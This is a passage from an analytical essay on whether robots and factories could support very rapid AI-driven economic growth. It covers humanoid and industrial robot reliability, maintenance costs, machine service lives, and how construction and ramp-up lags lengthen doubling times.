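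Some cells do much worse than average. *Developing reliability centered maintenance in automotive robotic welding machines* (Alaka, Mpofu and colleagues, 2025) describes a welding cell at a South African car-parts supplier. Its availability was 70 to 72 percent, but the supplier needed 97 percent to meet demand. Maintenance staff logged 460 faults from 2020 to 2022, most often in the water supply (95), the dressing of the welding tips (80), the clamps (60) and the light curtains that protect workers (60). The robot itself got stuck 50 times. The downtime in the study's summary adds up to only 77 hours in three years, far too little to explain an availability of 70 percent, so the log is better evidence of what fails than of how often it fails.

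Simple handling robots can run for a long time. *A Data-Assisted Reliability Model for Carrier-Assisted Cold Data Storage Systems* (2019) analyzes robots that fetch cartridges in data-storage libraries. The robots averaged about 580,000 exchanges before a critical failure, which would take about 9,700 hours at one exchange a minute. The risk of failure was higher early on. On the fitted curve, a robot that had completed 100,000 exchanges was a third as likely to fail on the next one as a robot that had completed 1,000.

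### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid robots have a much shorter record. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 of them in 2025. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

*F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, by the American robot maker Figure, is one of the more detailed accounts of robots doing factory work. It describes an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02 robots placed sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture, three per cycle, to within 5 millimeters. The robots worked 10-hour shifts on weekdays, loaded more than 90,000 parts and ran for over 1,250 hours.

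At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts would take 30,000 cycles, or 700 hours at the required 84 seconds per cycle. The other 550 hours could include waiting for the line, slower early runs and stops, but Figure does not give a breakdown.

Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" but gives no count. It says the forearm failed most often because the designers had to fit three directions of wrist movement into a small, hot space. In the next model, Figure 03, they removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist, which leaves fewer parts that can fail. The record covers only 1,250 hours, or 125 ten-hour shifts. Even with no failures, that is too short to show with 95 percent confidence that the mean time between failures is above about 420 hours. BMW is nonetheless expanding its humanoid tests at Spartanburg and at Leipzig in Germany, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot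 Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026).

Other manufacturers have had more trouble with hardware. In mid-2025, Digitimes reported that Tesla had paused production of Optimus after building close to 1,000 robots, whose joint motors overheated, transmissions wore out early and batteries ran down too soon. That November, He Xiaopeng, chairman of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, said his company's humanoids wore rapidly when they tightened screws in tests. GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025) also quotes him on the price of a robot hand, which equals several years of a worker's pay.

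Batteries limit working time even when nothing breaks. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. A robot that worked for three hours and then charged for one would be at work 75 percent of the time. Swapping batteries would recover nearly all of the lost time but would require extra batteries.

A robot can also fail without breaking, because it drops something or meets a situation it cannot handle. At BMW, Figure aimed for correct placement in more than 99 percent of cycles and no human interventions. A 10-hour shift fits about 430 cycles, so the accuracy target alone allows up to four failed cycles a shift. Assembly Magazine notes that Figure did not share how well the robots met these goals.

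More recent results are better, though still hard to compare. IIoT World reports that the G2, a humanoid from the Chinese company AGIBOT, worked on an electronics production line for 140 hours without a break in 2026, with a 99.9 percent success rate. If each task took 30 seconds, for example, that would mean about one failure per eight-hour shift. Digit, a humanoid that Agility Robotics has placed in several customers' facilities, has logged over 65,000 operating hours, according to the same article, but that total does not measure how often a person had to step in.

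In November 2026, AGIBOT had six humanoids work a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. Neely's *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (2026) reports that four finished. One walked out of the store when it could not get around a full rubbish bin, and another could not stock the shelves. The same week, two of Xiaomi's humanoids sorted parts in a factory for eight hours without a malfunction, but the company would not say how many parts they sorted.

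O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, points out that powered-on time can include interventions, resets and pauses for overheated motors. AGIBOT has proposed measuring fleets by the number of active robots, multiplied by the hours each works without help and by its output relative to a person's. If companies published such figures along with repair times, outsiders could fill in most of the formula above.

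### Lee's motor and Brooks's fingers

Timothy Lee doubts that AI will become self-sufficient partly because he has watched simple robots spread slowly. Six years before his debate with Ajeya Cotra, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that making the robots reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, and that maintenance labor reduced thin profits.

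Lee expects humanoids to have the same problem, but worse. In his debate with Cotra, he grants that costs fall along a predictable learning curve once mass production begins, but repairability is a separate problem. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn down would not be economically viable, however cheaply it was made.

The trip back to the factory reduces the robot's availability more than the weekly failure itself. If the robot runs nonstop for a week and then spends two weeks in transit and repair, it is available a third of the time. If another robot on site can fit a new motor in four hours, availability is 98 percent and repair takes up 2.4 percent of working time. The owner would still have to buy about 50 motors a year for each robot, which could be a serious cost. Lee's example is therefore a good argument against selling today's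 humanoids to scattered customers, but a weaker one against a large robot-run factory with its own workshop.

Lee concedes that if AI systems needed only a thousand robot bodies, they could get by with machines that broke down weekly, by constantly repairing or replacing them. He thinks they would need tens of millions. But the share of labor spent on repair is the same for a thousand robots as for ten million. The number of robots matters more because the work is spread out. Lee mentions mines, logging, telephone poles and crawl spaces, and spare robots and parts are most expensive to provide at small, distant sites.

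In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers with enough strength, robustness and working life for real industrial use. He has built humanoids since 1992, and his former company sold thousands of them to factories. The dominant robot hands are still suction cups and the parallel-jaw gripper of the mid-1960s, which has two flat fingers that open and close. If Brooks is right, hands are the least reliable part in the series, and their many joints make failure more likely.

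Brooks also worries about falls. Today's walking robots are stiff and keep their balance by putting a lot of energy into their legs. When one falls, its legs can swing hard into whatever is nearby. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass, and the energy involved, by about eight, so a full-sized robot may be dangerous even if a small one seems safe. Brooks advises people to stay three meters away from a full-sized walking robot. His concern is human safety, which matters less in a factory without people, but a falling robot could also damage itself and nearby machines.

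Brooks still expects plenty of "humanoids" within 15 years, but with wheels for feet and often grippers or suction cups for hands. Such designs would avoid much of his own objection. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but Denain and Rivière, on the other side of the debate, make a similar point. They note that logistics and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity, and that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee also thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

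### Whether bodies or software are the bigger limit

Cotra replies that humanoids are not very useful today mainly because of their "brains", as was true of self-driving cars. Some field evidence supports her. Neither robot that failed in the Shanghai store had broken. In the industrial cells, most stops came from brief problems outside the robot that an alert operator could fix, and nearly half of the robot faults were position errors. Capable control software could handle many of these problems, and might also reduce wear by moving the robot more gently and detecting a failing bearing early.

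The evidence from Tesla and Xpeng suggests that the problem is hardware. Software alone cannot make a transmission last under heavy load, but it could make worn parts matter less if robots became skilled enough to repair each other. Modular designs would make those repairs easier. If a robot could swap a failed forearm for a working one in half an hour, a machine that averages 40 hours of operation between failures would be available 99 percent of the time instead of 80. Someone would still have to repair the forearm, but the rest of the robot could keep working in the meantime. However, modular designs need extra connectors, which can also fail.

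The mean time between failures (MTBF) of industrial arms rose from 500 hours in the Unimate data of 1974 to about 30,000 in Toyota's results of 2007. This sixtyfold gain took 33 years, and those arms had only five or six joints and repeated the same movements all day. A humanoid would need a much smaller gain, since a few hundred hours between breakdowns is enough when repairs are quick. Engineers would also need time to test the robots before they could be sure they had achieved it.

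## Maintenance and wear as a drag on growth

Machines need new bearings, lubricant, paint and the attention of mechanics, and eventually they need replacing. The labor and steel used for this upkeep can't go into new factories, so the net replication rate is lower than the gross rate. Robots account for only part of the upkeep, since furnaces, cranes, power lines and buildings wear out too.

Wear matters less the faster the economy is growing. Binder notes that most reinvestment today replaces worn-out capital. That share falls as growth speeds up. If a stock of equipment and buildings loses 8 percent a year, its owners have to add 11 percent a year to make it grow by 3 percent, and almost three-quarters of that is replacement. To make it grow at Binder's headline rate of 59 percent, they have to add 67 percent a year, and only about an eighth of that is replacement. Wear would have to be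 several times worse than it is now to slow a very fast-growing economy by much, and some people who work with industrial machinery think that it would be.

### A car driven a million miles

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates what humanoid robots would cost to run once factories made them in very large numbers. A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about $0.40 an hour in hardware. He originally left maintenance out of this estimate.

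In 2025, a commenter called FrontierSummit objected to this omission. FrontierSummit described flying to Monterrey, a Mexican city full of new automated plants, on planes where about 80 percent of the passengers seemed to be technicians. Many wore equipment manufacturers' polo shirts and were going to service the machines. If a robot's motor or touch sensor failed, the owner might have to fly in two technicians and pay for three days of hotels and meals on top of their salaries. FrontierSummit expected AI to become good at diagnosing and repairing robots soon, but thought that sensors and electromechanical parts would improve more slowly.

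Todd replied that he was picturing a world with as many robot repair shops as car repair shops, and that a robot with a three-year life might not need much maintenance. He guessed that a car's upkeep costs less than 10 percent of its price per year. FrontierSummit answered that ordinary cars are a poor guide because they spend most of their time parked. The average American drives 45,000 miles in three years. A car that ran 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in that time, and would probably go through two engines and three transmissions, if it could be kept running at all. It would need 22 times as much maintenance, costing "more like 220%" of its price per year. Todd conceded that his hardware costs could be off by a factor of two.

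The mileage is a little high. Twenty hours a day for three years is 21,900 hours, so a million miles requires an average speed of 46 miles an hour, which means mostly highway driving. At 30 miles an hour, the car would cover about 660,000 miles.

The larger problem is the period that the 220 percent covers. Todd's 10 percent was a yearly figure, so multiplying it by 22 gives 220 percent a year, or 660 percent over the robot's three-year life. With the purchase price included, the robot would cost 7.6 times its price, far more than the factor of two that Todd conceded. If the 220 percent covers all three years, the total is 3.2 times the price. Todd has since added maintenance to the post at 33 percent of the purchase price a year, which roughly doubles the cost over three years but is only 15 percent of the yearly rate that the multiplication gives.

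Costs per mile suggest that 220 percent is reasonable as a three-year total. American drivers pay very roughly 10 cents a mile for maintenance, repairs and tires. At that rate, a million miles would cost $100,000, or 2.2 times the price of a $45,000 car. Todd's guess of 10 percent a year was therefore too high for an ordinary car, whose maintenance costs about 3 percent of its price a year, and multiplying the guess by 22 made the error much larger. Heavy trucks need less maintenance relative to their price, because manufacturers design them for long distances. At about 20 cents a mile, a $170,000 truck would need $200,000 of maintenance over a million miles. If it drove that distance in three years, maintenance would cost 39 percent of its price a year, close to Todd's revised figure.

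A humanoid robot has many more joints than a truck. FrontierSummit also compared it to a $10,000 office copier, which likewise consists of motors, cameras and computers, and a copier run day and night would soon need frequent repairs. But a cheap robot stays competitive even on the highest reading of the objection. If upkeep is 220 percent of the purchase price a year, it comes to $2.50 an hour for a $10,000 robot. The total hardware cost is then about $2.90 an hour, a tenth of the $30 at which Binder values an hour of labor. The objection is much stronger for expensive robots. Todd puts today's humanoids at about $100,000, and at that price the same percentages give a total of $29 an hour.

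Owners would also pay only so much for repairs. If maintenance costs 220 percent of a robot's price each year, the owner spends the price of a new robot every five and a half months. If an unmaintained robot lasted longer than that, running it until it broke and buying another would be cheaper. High maintenance costs therefore lead to short service lives.

### How long machines have to last

Suppose that every machine works for exactly L years and then goes to scrap, while the stock grows at a steady rate g. The machines in use today are the ones that factories built in the last L years. Factories built fewer machines in the past, so the number from a years ago is e^(−ga) times the number they build now. Adding up all ages from zero to L gives

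stock = machines built per year × (1 − e^(−gL)) / g

Dividing the machines built per year by the stock gives

gross replication rate = g / (1 − e^(−gL))

If you know the gross rate and the service life, you can find g by trial and error. The table lists the results for a gross rate of 0.8 a year. Its last column is for machines that have the same average life but fail at random, with new ones as likely to fail as old ones.

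| Service life | Doubling time | Share retiring each year | Share retiring if the stock were constant | Doubling time with random failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.87 years | 0.03% | 10% | 1.0 years |
| 5 years | 0.88 years | 1.6% | 20% | 1.2 years |
| 3 years | 1.0 years | 10% | 33% | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 1.4 years | 29% | 50% | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 years | 2.8 years | 55% | 67% | 5.2 years |
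| 1.25 years | never | 80% | 80% | never |

Whether self-copying machines last one year or three affects growth far more than whether they last five or ten. Halving the service life from ten years to five adds about six days to the doubling time, while halving it from three years to one and a half almost triples the doubling time. At 1.25 years, each machine makes exactly one copy before it wears out (0.8 copies a year times 1.25 years), so the stock stays constant.

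Long-lived machines are a small burden because a fast-growing stock is young. When the stock doubles every year, machines reaching the end of a three-year life were built when the stock was about an eighth of its present size. Only 10 percent of the machines retire each year, compared with a third in a stock of constant size, and the average machine is one year old instead of a year and a half. With a ten-year life, the average age is about a year and three months instead of five years, and almost none retire.

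Random failure slows growth more because some machines break before they have done much work. The formula (R − 1)/L for the net replication rate assumes random failure, so it gives longer doubling times. Doubling times for most real equipment probably fall between the two columns, although machines with many early defects could have longer ones than either column shows.

Having young machines also only delays the need to replace them. If a stock of machines with three-year lives stopped growing, the share that needed replacing would rise from 10 percent a year to an average of 33 percent, peaking three years after growth stopped, when the last large batches wore out. Fast growth can also hide poor durability. A company that doubles its number of robots every year has few old ones, so it may build most of its fleet before it learns what fails after 20,000 hours.

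### Wear across the rest of industry

Ordinary industrial equipment lasts much longer than the critical 1.25 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses depreciation rates of 10 to 20 percent a year for equipment and 2 to 4 percent for structures, which correspond to average lives of five to ten years and 25 to 50 years. Capital in electronics factories is mostly short-lived equipment and depreciates by over 15 percent a year. Utilities' capital depreciates by only about 3 percent a year because most of it is in power stations, transmission lines and other long-lived structures. Binder estimates that utilities' plants run for 140 of the week's 168 hours, so nearly continuous operation doesn't by itself mean rapid wear, though the utilities figure is better evidence for structures than for anything with moving parts.

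Binder applies these rates per calendar year, which probably overstates replacement in one respect, because the rates come from an economy with an older stock. Equipment that loses 15 percent a year lasts 6.7 years on average. If every piece lasted exactly that long, an economy growing at 0.59 a year would retire only about 1 percent of that equipment annually. But the official figures also include gradual loss of value with age, so they don't translate exactly into retirements.

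Calendar depreciation rates may understate wear, since most machines would run for more hours than they did in 2017. Binder therefore tests what happens if depreciation rises in proportion to output. With free labor, the growth rate at emergency utilization falls from 0.85 to 0.825 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by nine days. At the theoretical maximum, it falls from 1.38 to 1.29 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by about two weeks.

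These effects are small but about the right size. At the theoretical maximum, the economy gets roughly 2.3 times as much out of the same equipment as it did in 2017. If normal wear on the whole stock, including buildings, is 7 percent a year, then 2.3 times as much wear is 16 percent, 9 points more. Binder points out that buildings and pipelines weather even when nobody uses them, and that much of measured depreciation is obsolescence, which wouldn't occur in a model with fixed technology.

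Wear could still rise faster than running hours. A machine that never stops may run hotter, and mechanics have fewer chances to catch a small fault before it grows. If nonstop operation made the whole stock wear out five times as fast, depreciation would rise by 28 percentage points and growth would fall from 1.38 to about 1.10, but the economy would still double in under eight months. A multiplier like FrontierSummit's, 22 times normal wear, would stop growth if it applied to all equipment and buildings. That multiplier makes sense for a car that stands idle most of the day, but a steel mill or power station that already works long shifts can't run for 22 times as many hours.

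### Why expensive robots matter less than expensive factories

Robots could wear out much faster than other capital without slowing growth much, because they are a small part of the capital stock. At the prices Binder assumes, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, and data centers make up another 0.5 percent.

In his results, the economy doubles in 0.81 years with free labor at emergency utilization. Paying for robots and computing adds 0.07 years, or less than four weeks. This addition grows roughly in proportion to their cost, so they would add about 0.7 years if they cost ten times as much. Doubling the cost of a robot would barely change the doubling time.

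The same pattern gives a rough estimate of how much Todd's concession slows growth. If maintenance doubles the lifetime cost of robots, the economy takes at most about four weeks longer to double. On the most pessimistic reading of the exchange, where lifetime cost is 7.6 times the purchase price, each doubling takes about five and a half months longer. Both figures are too high because the calculation raises the cost of computing as well as robots, and counts all maintenance as if owners paid for it on the first day.

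Binder's model seems to leave out the cost of maintenance. Industries in the model buy robot bodies, electricity and computing from data centers, but they pay no separate charge for servicing the robots. At his price of $30,000 a robot, even annual maintenance at 220 percent of the purchase price would be only $66,000, against the $260,000 worth of labor he expects a robot to do each year. The payback time would rise from six weeks to eight. At $100,000 a robot, the same percentage would take up $220,000 of the $260,000, and the robot would need two and a half years to pay for itself, which is most of its life if it lasts only three years. Frequent repairs are therefore a serious objection to a robot economy only if robots also stay expensive.

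### What countries spend on upkeep

Machines and buildings other than robots make up most of the capital stock, so their upkeep matters more than that of robots. Economists have usually paid little attention to upkeep. *Maintenance and Repair* (McGrattan and Schmitz 1999) points out that standard growth models assume a firm makes no further decisions about a machine after buying it.

The best national figures come from a long-running Canadian survey of capital and repair spending. Between 1956 and 1993, maintenance and repair averaged about 6.3 percent of GDP. This was roughly a third of spending on new investment, a little less than spending on education (6.8 percent), and more than four times spending on research and development (1.4 percent). If a country's equipment and buildings are worth two to three times its GDP, maintaining them at this rate takes 2 to 3 percent of their value each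 year.

Using data from manufacturers, Thomas and Weiss of NIST estimate in *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery* that maintenance costs and related losses in American factories average $222 billion a year. Their fuller report, *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance*, says the estimate is for 2016 and covers only discrete manufacturing, which includes cars and machinery but not chemicals or oil refining. The $222 billion is 4 percent of the $5.4 trillion of capital in all American manufacturing. The true share must be higher, because the industries in the survey hold only part of that capital. If they hold half, it is 8 percent. But the total also includes losses from inadequate maintenance, so not all of it is spending on repairs.

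Buildings also need upkeep. BCIS's *Economic Significance of Maintenance Report* (2024) puts building maintenance in the United Kingdom at £86.1 billion in 2022, its highest share of GDP in ten years. But much of any country's building stock is homes and shops, and an economy organized to grow as fast as possible would not need to multiply those.

All of these figures are single-digit percentages of the stock, while Binder calculates a gross replication rate of well over 50 percent. His calculation also already includes most of the spending, so subtracting the full amount would count that part twice.

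Some upkeep may still be missing. Schmitz reports that maintenance is partly a substitute for investment, and largely so during some episodes. Firms can put off repairs for years and let their equipment run down, so one year's table might include fewer repairs than the machines needed. Upkeep of public infrastructure may be missing too. When a government repairs a road with tax money, the cost doesn't appear among the purchases of the trucking companies that use it. Binder adds highways, water systems and public utilities to the capital that industry requires, which raises the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

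Neither gap looks large enough to change the result. If upkeep on that extra $7 trillion were 3 percent a year and Binder's model left all of it out, the missing upkeep would equal about 0.6 percent of the total stock. If firms in 2017 had also done only half the repairs their equipment needed, the model might be missing upkeep worth another 2 or 3 percent of the stock. Together, these omissions would lower his headline growth rate from 0.59 to about 0.56 and lengthen the doubling time by less than a month.

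Better maintenance could recover some of this. Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to repair a machine shortly before it would fail. NIST compared factories that did less than half of their maintenance after breakdowns, and found that the half relying most on prediction had 15 percent less downtime and 87 percent fewer defects than the other half. Well-run factories may be more likely to adopt the method, so the numbers don't show how much of the difference it caused. Still, AI would presumably be good at continuously monitoring thousands of sensors.

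### Cheap machines that wear out sooner

Proponents also reply that machines should wear out sooner in a fast-growing economy. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder observes that if the economy doubles every year, it grows more than a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. By the time the machine is old, it is a negligible part of the stock, so there is little point in paying extra for its later years. He made the same case for cheap, disposable infrastructure in his interview with Forethought.

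The service-life formula shows how the choice depends on growth. Multiplying a machine's price by g/(1 − e^(−gL)) gives the yearly cost of keeping one in service, where g is now the return the money could earn elsewhere. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 20 years, while another that does the same work costs $60 and lasts five.

| Return available elsewhere | $100 machine, 20 years | $60 machine, 5 years |
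|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | $7.90 a year | $13.60 a year |
| 70% a year | $70.00 a year | $43.30 a year |

At today's returns, the durable machine is much cheaper, but when capital can grow by 70 percent a year, the short-lived one costs almost two-fifths less. At that rate, it is worth making a machine that lasts three years instead of 20 if this saves more than about 12 percent of the price. A machine that lasts one year would have to cost about half as much as the 20-year machine to be worthwhile.

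The depreciation rates in official data partly reflect firms' choices. American firms buy durable equipment because interest rates are low and mechanics are expensive, but a robot economy could accept more wear in exchange for cheaper machines. Using a model that includes construction lags, Binder estimates that this could raise the growth rate from 0.68 to just under 0.85 a year. About half of the gain comes from flimsier buildings, and another large part comes from road vehicles and machinery.

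Binder is less sure of this estimate than of some others, with good reason. Engineers can't make everything flimsier. The load on a foundation determines its size, a power line needs enough metal to carry its current without overheating, and a furnace lining has to withstand the furnace's heat. Binder took his limits on how much flimsier designers could make each type of equipment from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and he acknowledges that no measurements support them. The total may be more reliable than the individual estimates, because those estimates allow little change for the many goods that have to meet fixed physical requirements.

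Short-lived equipment could also be less reliable than durable equipment. A cheap gearbox may break down several times before it wears out. If saving on materials caused frequent stoppages, they could cost more than the lower purchase price saves. Binder's trade-off includes the cost of replacing equipment sooner, but it has no term for breakdowns before replacement.

The strategy also depends on growth staying fast. Once growth stops, an economy whose machines last five years has to replace about 20 percent of them every year, compared with 5 percent for machines that last 20 years. Investors who expected growth to slow within a few years would go back to buying durable equipment, even at a higher price.

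## Building new factories and bringing them to full output

A new factory produces nothing until it is finished, and it usually runs below its rated output for months afterwards. Industry could still double in one year even if factories took two years to build, provided existing factories made enough equipment to keep many new ones under construction at once. The wait would still reduce output, because the materials in an unfinished factory could have been productive elsewhere. The size of that loss depends on how long each stage takes and how much robots could shorten it.

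### From an empty site to rated output

The owner first needs a site and permits, plus a design if nobody has built such a plant before. Builders then put up the structure while suppliers make the equipment, and installers connect the machines to power, pipes and one another. Commissioning, the testing of the finished plant, ends with its first output. Output then rises to the rated level during ramp-up.

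| Stage | Work that more robot labor could shorten | What else sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Surveys, drawings, applications | Decisions by officials, public hearings |
| Construction | Earthmoving, steelwork, wiring | Curing concrete, weather, room for crews |
| Equipment delivery | Assembly at the supplier's plant | The supplier's order book, shipping |
| Installation | Placing, connecting and aligning machines | Late or missing parts |
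| Commissioning | Inspections, minor repairs | Test runs at working temperature and pressure |
| Ramp-up | Tending the line, clearing stoppages | Faults that appear only in operation, redesign |

American construction sites work about 40 hours a week, so robots that worked all 168 hours would put in 4.2 times as many. If construction time depended only on hours worked, a two-year job would take under six months. If half of the original two years were spent curing concrete, waiting for deliveries and on other things that longer shifts don't speed up, the job would still take about 15 months.

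A factory's builders can't easily speed up equipment deliveries. Standard machinery arrives within weeks, but specialized equipment can take over a year, often because the supplier has other orders to fill first. Suppliers could shorten the wait by expanding, but they would first have to wait for their own new factories.

In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a 1981 study for the research institute RAND, Merrow, Phillips and Myers give the average length of each stage for 44 North American chemical, oil and minerals plants. Most were pioneer plants, which used some technology for the first time. Research took 25 months on average, project definition (choosing the site, scope and layout) 14, engineering design 20, construction 24 and start-up 7. The stages partly overlapped, since construction usually began before the design was half finished.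 A company that copied an existing plant could skip most of the research, definition and design. The most common causes of delay during construction were late materials, labor shortages, low productivity, bad weather and strikes. Robots would solve the labor problems, but materials could still arrive late.

### How fast companies build today

Denain and Rivière expect a robot factory to take 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is unlimited, where 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, it takes two years or more. Refitting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. They cite a 3-million-square-foot Ford plant in Louisville, which took 8 to 10 months to convert to electric vehicles.

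The time it takes to build a factory and bring it to full output doesn't limit how many factories companies can build at once. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas to make 10 million humanoids a year. Building all 20 at the same time would take around 40,000 construction workers, which is not many for a large country.

Tesla's plant in Shanghai is the usual example of a fast build. Binder cites 168 days of construction, and Denain and Rivière count eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. The two figures may describe the same period, since 168 working days is almost eight months. Neither figure includes the increase to full output. At the end of 2019, a year after groundbreaking, Tesla had made just under 1,000 saleable cars there. It had also shown that the line could run at more than 3,000 cars a week, though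 not yet with battery packs made in Shanghai. Tesla was also building a car that it had already learned to make in California, after a long struggle.

New factories take time to build and bring to full output, even under wartime urgency. The United States took four years to create a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War, although output more than quadrupled each year once production took off.

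Owners could avoid some construction by converting existing buildings and machines. In the Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar expect this to help in the early years, and think robot technology will have improved by the time new factories are needed. Binder tested the idea for the whole economy with a model in which existing capital could be scrapped and its components reused. The first doubling of energy output came at most a few months sooner, even when he assumed that an unrealistically large share of the capital's value could be recovered. Most existing capital is already used to make things people need, and much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use for building factories. Conversion is therefore more useful for making the first few million robots than for doubling the economy.

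### What happens after the first output

In the RAND data, plants averaged only about 40 percent of their design output in the first three months and 72 percent in months 7 to 12. (The text also gives 63 percent for months 7 to 9 with little improvement afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with 72, but the averages for separate groups of plants support 72.) Owners normally plan on 85 to 95 percent. Of the 43 plants with data, 22 fell short of 85 percent and about ten produced less than half of their design output. Merrow and colleagues consider a plant very unlikely to improve much after its first year unless the owner rebuilds part of it. Firms permanently lowered the official capacity of many of the worst performers.

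Some industries have had much longer start-ups. *Prediction of Plant Startup Progress, Duration, and Lost Capacity* examined plants that used continuous casting, then a new process, in which molten steel solidifies into one unbroken strand. The median plant took 30 months from its first good unit to regular production at full capacity. According to the study, six-year start-ups are not unusual for industrial plants.

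In 1998, the metallurgist Terry McNulty plotted the output of 41 mineral and chemical plants against time since commissioning and sorted the plants into four typical curves. *The Ramp up Series Beyond the Curves* (2025), from Hatch, an engineering firm that works with McNulty, lists what the plants on each curve had in common. Those with the fastest ramp-up used mature technology, had completed detailed pilot tests and had trained staff. Some of the slowest had prototype equipment in two or more critical steps, and some had owners who did not understand the chemistry. McNulty has since examined about 140 plants. Roughly half followed the fastest curve, while the rest failed to reach design capacity within a reasonable time.

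Despite better tools, a quarter of ramp-ups still fail, according to Hatch's *Part 5 The ramp up series Beyond the curves* (2026).

Factories that assemble products can have the same trouble. Tesla began making the Model 3 in California in July 2017 and planned to reach 5,000 a week by the end of the year. It made 2,425 in the fourth quarter and did not make 5,000 in a week until the end of June 2018. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that excessive automation had been a mistake, and the company reached its target partly by adding a simpler assembly line in a tent. Tesla's robots were far less adaptable than those an industrial explosion would require, but the case shows that automating a line can slow its ramp-up.

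Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, made the first cell at its Skellefteå plant in December 2021. In 2023 the plant produced less than 1 percent of its planned 16 gigawatt-hours a year, and Northvolt went bankrupt in March 2025.

There is little evidence so far on how quickly humanoid robot factories can reach full output. Denain and Rivière estimate that RoboFab, Agility Robotics' factory, makes 150 to 500 robots a year, while the company's target is 10,000. Weak demand may explain much of the gap, so the gap is poor evidence of how fast the factory could increase production if customers wanted more robots.

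### Copies of a proven plant

First-of-a-kind plants account for much of this bad record. In the RAND data, the nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94 percent of design output in months 7 to 12, compared with 66 percent for plants with at least one. Merrow and colleagues found no effect of plant size, or of the total number of steps once they had accounted for the new ones.

Four factors explain about 90 percent of the variation between the plants. Each new step lowers output by about 10 percentage points. Output is also lower if engineers had trouble designing the waste handling, or if they calculated the flows of heat and material from theory instead of measuring them in earlier plants. Those flows determine how large each piece of equipment has to be. Handling mainly solids lowers output by another 18 points. The four factors would probably explain less of the variation in new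 data, because Merrow and colleagues chose them from a long list and had only 43 plants.

Plants that handled solids averaged 49 percent of design output, compared with 84 percent for those that handled liquids and gases. That is worrying for an industrial explosion, which would need many more mines, steel mills and cement works. But most of the solids plants were also poorly understood, with only about a quarter of their flow equations based on earlier plants. If the average solids plant had no new steps and engineers knew all its flows from experience, the RAND formula would predict 91 percent of design output. This is an extrapolation, since only two of the study's 15 solids plants reached even 85 percent.

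If an economy doubled every year with fixed technology, most of its plants would be copies of earlier ones. The first plant of each type might take years to work properly, but the owners could apply the lessons to thousands of others, so the delay would occur only once per design.

At TSMC's first chip plant in Arizona, copying a proven process made the ramp-up easier but did not make construction fast. The company started construction in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. It used a process that it had already run for years in Taiwan, and soon reported a share of working chips similar to that of its plants there.

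Copying might help less than this suggests, for two reasons. Binder's higher growth estimates depend on redesigning equipment to be cheaper and less durable, and every new design risks a slow start. The first factories to run without people would also be new in that respect, even if they used existing machines. McNulty and others find that experienced staff are important for a good ramp-up, partly because they have know-how that nobody has written down. A plant in ramp-up often needs about three times as many operators and maintenance workers as it will later. Robots could supply the extra labor, and AI could be copied to every site, but only after it had learned what experienced engineers know.

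Rushing engineering and construction can also slow the ramp-up to full output. Hatch lists fast-tracked engineering and construction among the features of plants that ramped up slowly. But the builders of the Bald Hill lithium plant in Australia fast-tracked the project, and it still ramped up faster than the best of McNulty's original curves.

### How a lag lowers the growth rate

Suppose that existing equipment can produce new equipment at a rate of g₀ a year, and that each new unit starts work τ years after the economy commits materials to it. The equipment that enters service today then comes from the smaller stock of τ years ago. If the stock grows at a steady rate g, that earlier stock was e^(−gτ) times as large as today's. This gives g = g₀ × e^(−gτ), or

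g × e^(gτ) = g₀

The table starts from a rate of 0.8 a year without any lag.

| Lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Equipment under construction, relative to equipment at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.87 years | 0% |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 35% |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 63% |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.8 years | 112% |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years | 233% |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 4.3 years | 398% |

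With a two-year lag, industry doubles in slightly less time than it takes to finish a factory, because builders start new factories continuously and each year's group is larger than the last. At any moment, more equipment is under construction than in use. Each additional year of lag adds less to the doubling time than the year before, because delay matters less when growth is slower. A lag ten times as long therefore only triples the doubling time.

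A lag cannot stop growth by itself. If machines wear out at a rate d and replicate at a gross rate G, the growth rate g satisfies (g + d) × e^(gτ) = G, where τ is the lag. When growth is zero, e^(gτ) equals one whatever the lag is, so G equals d and the threshold for replacement is the same with a ten-year lag as with none. A recurring lag lowers the growth rate by a constant factor.

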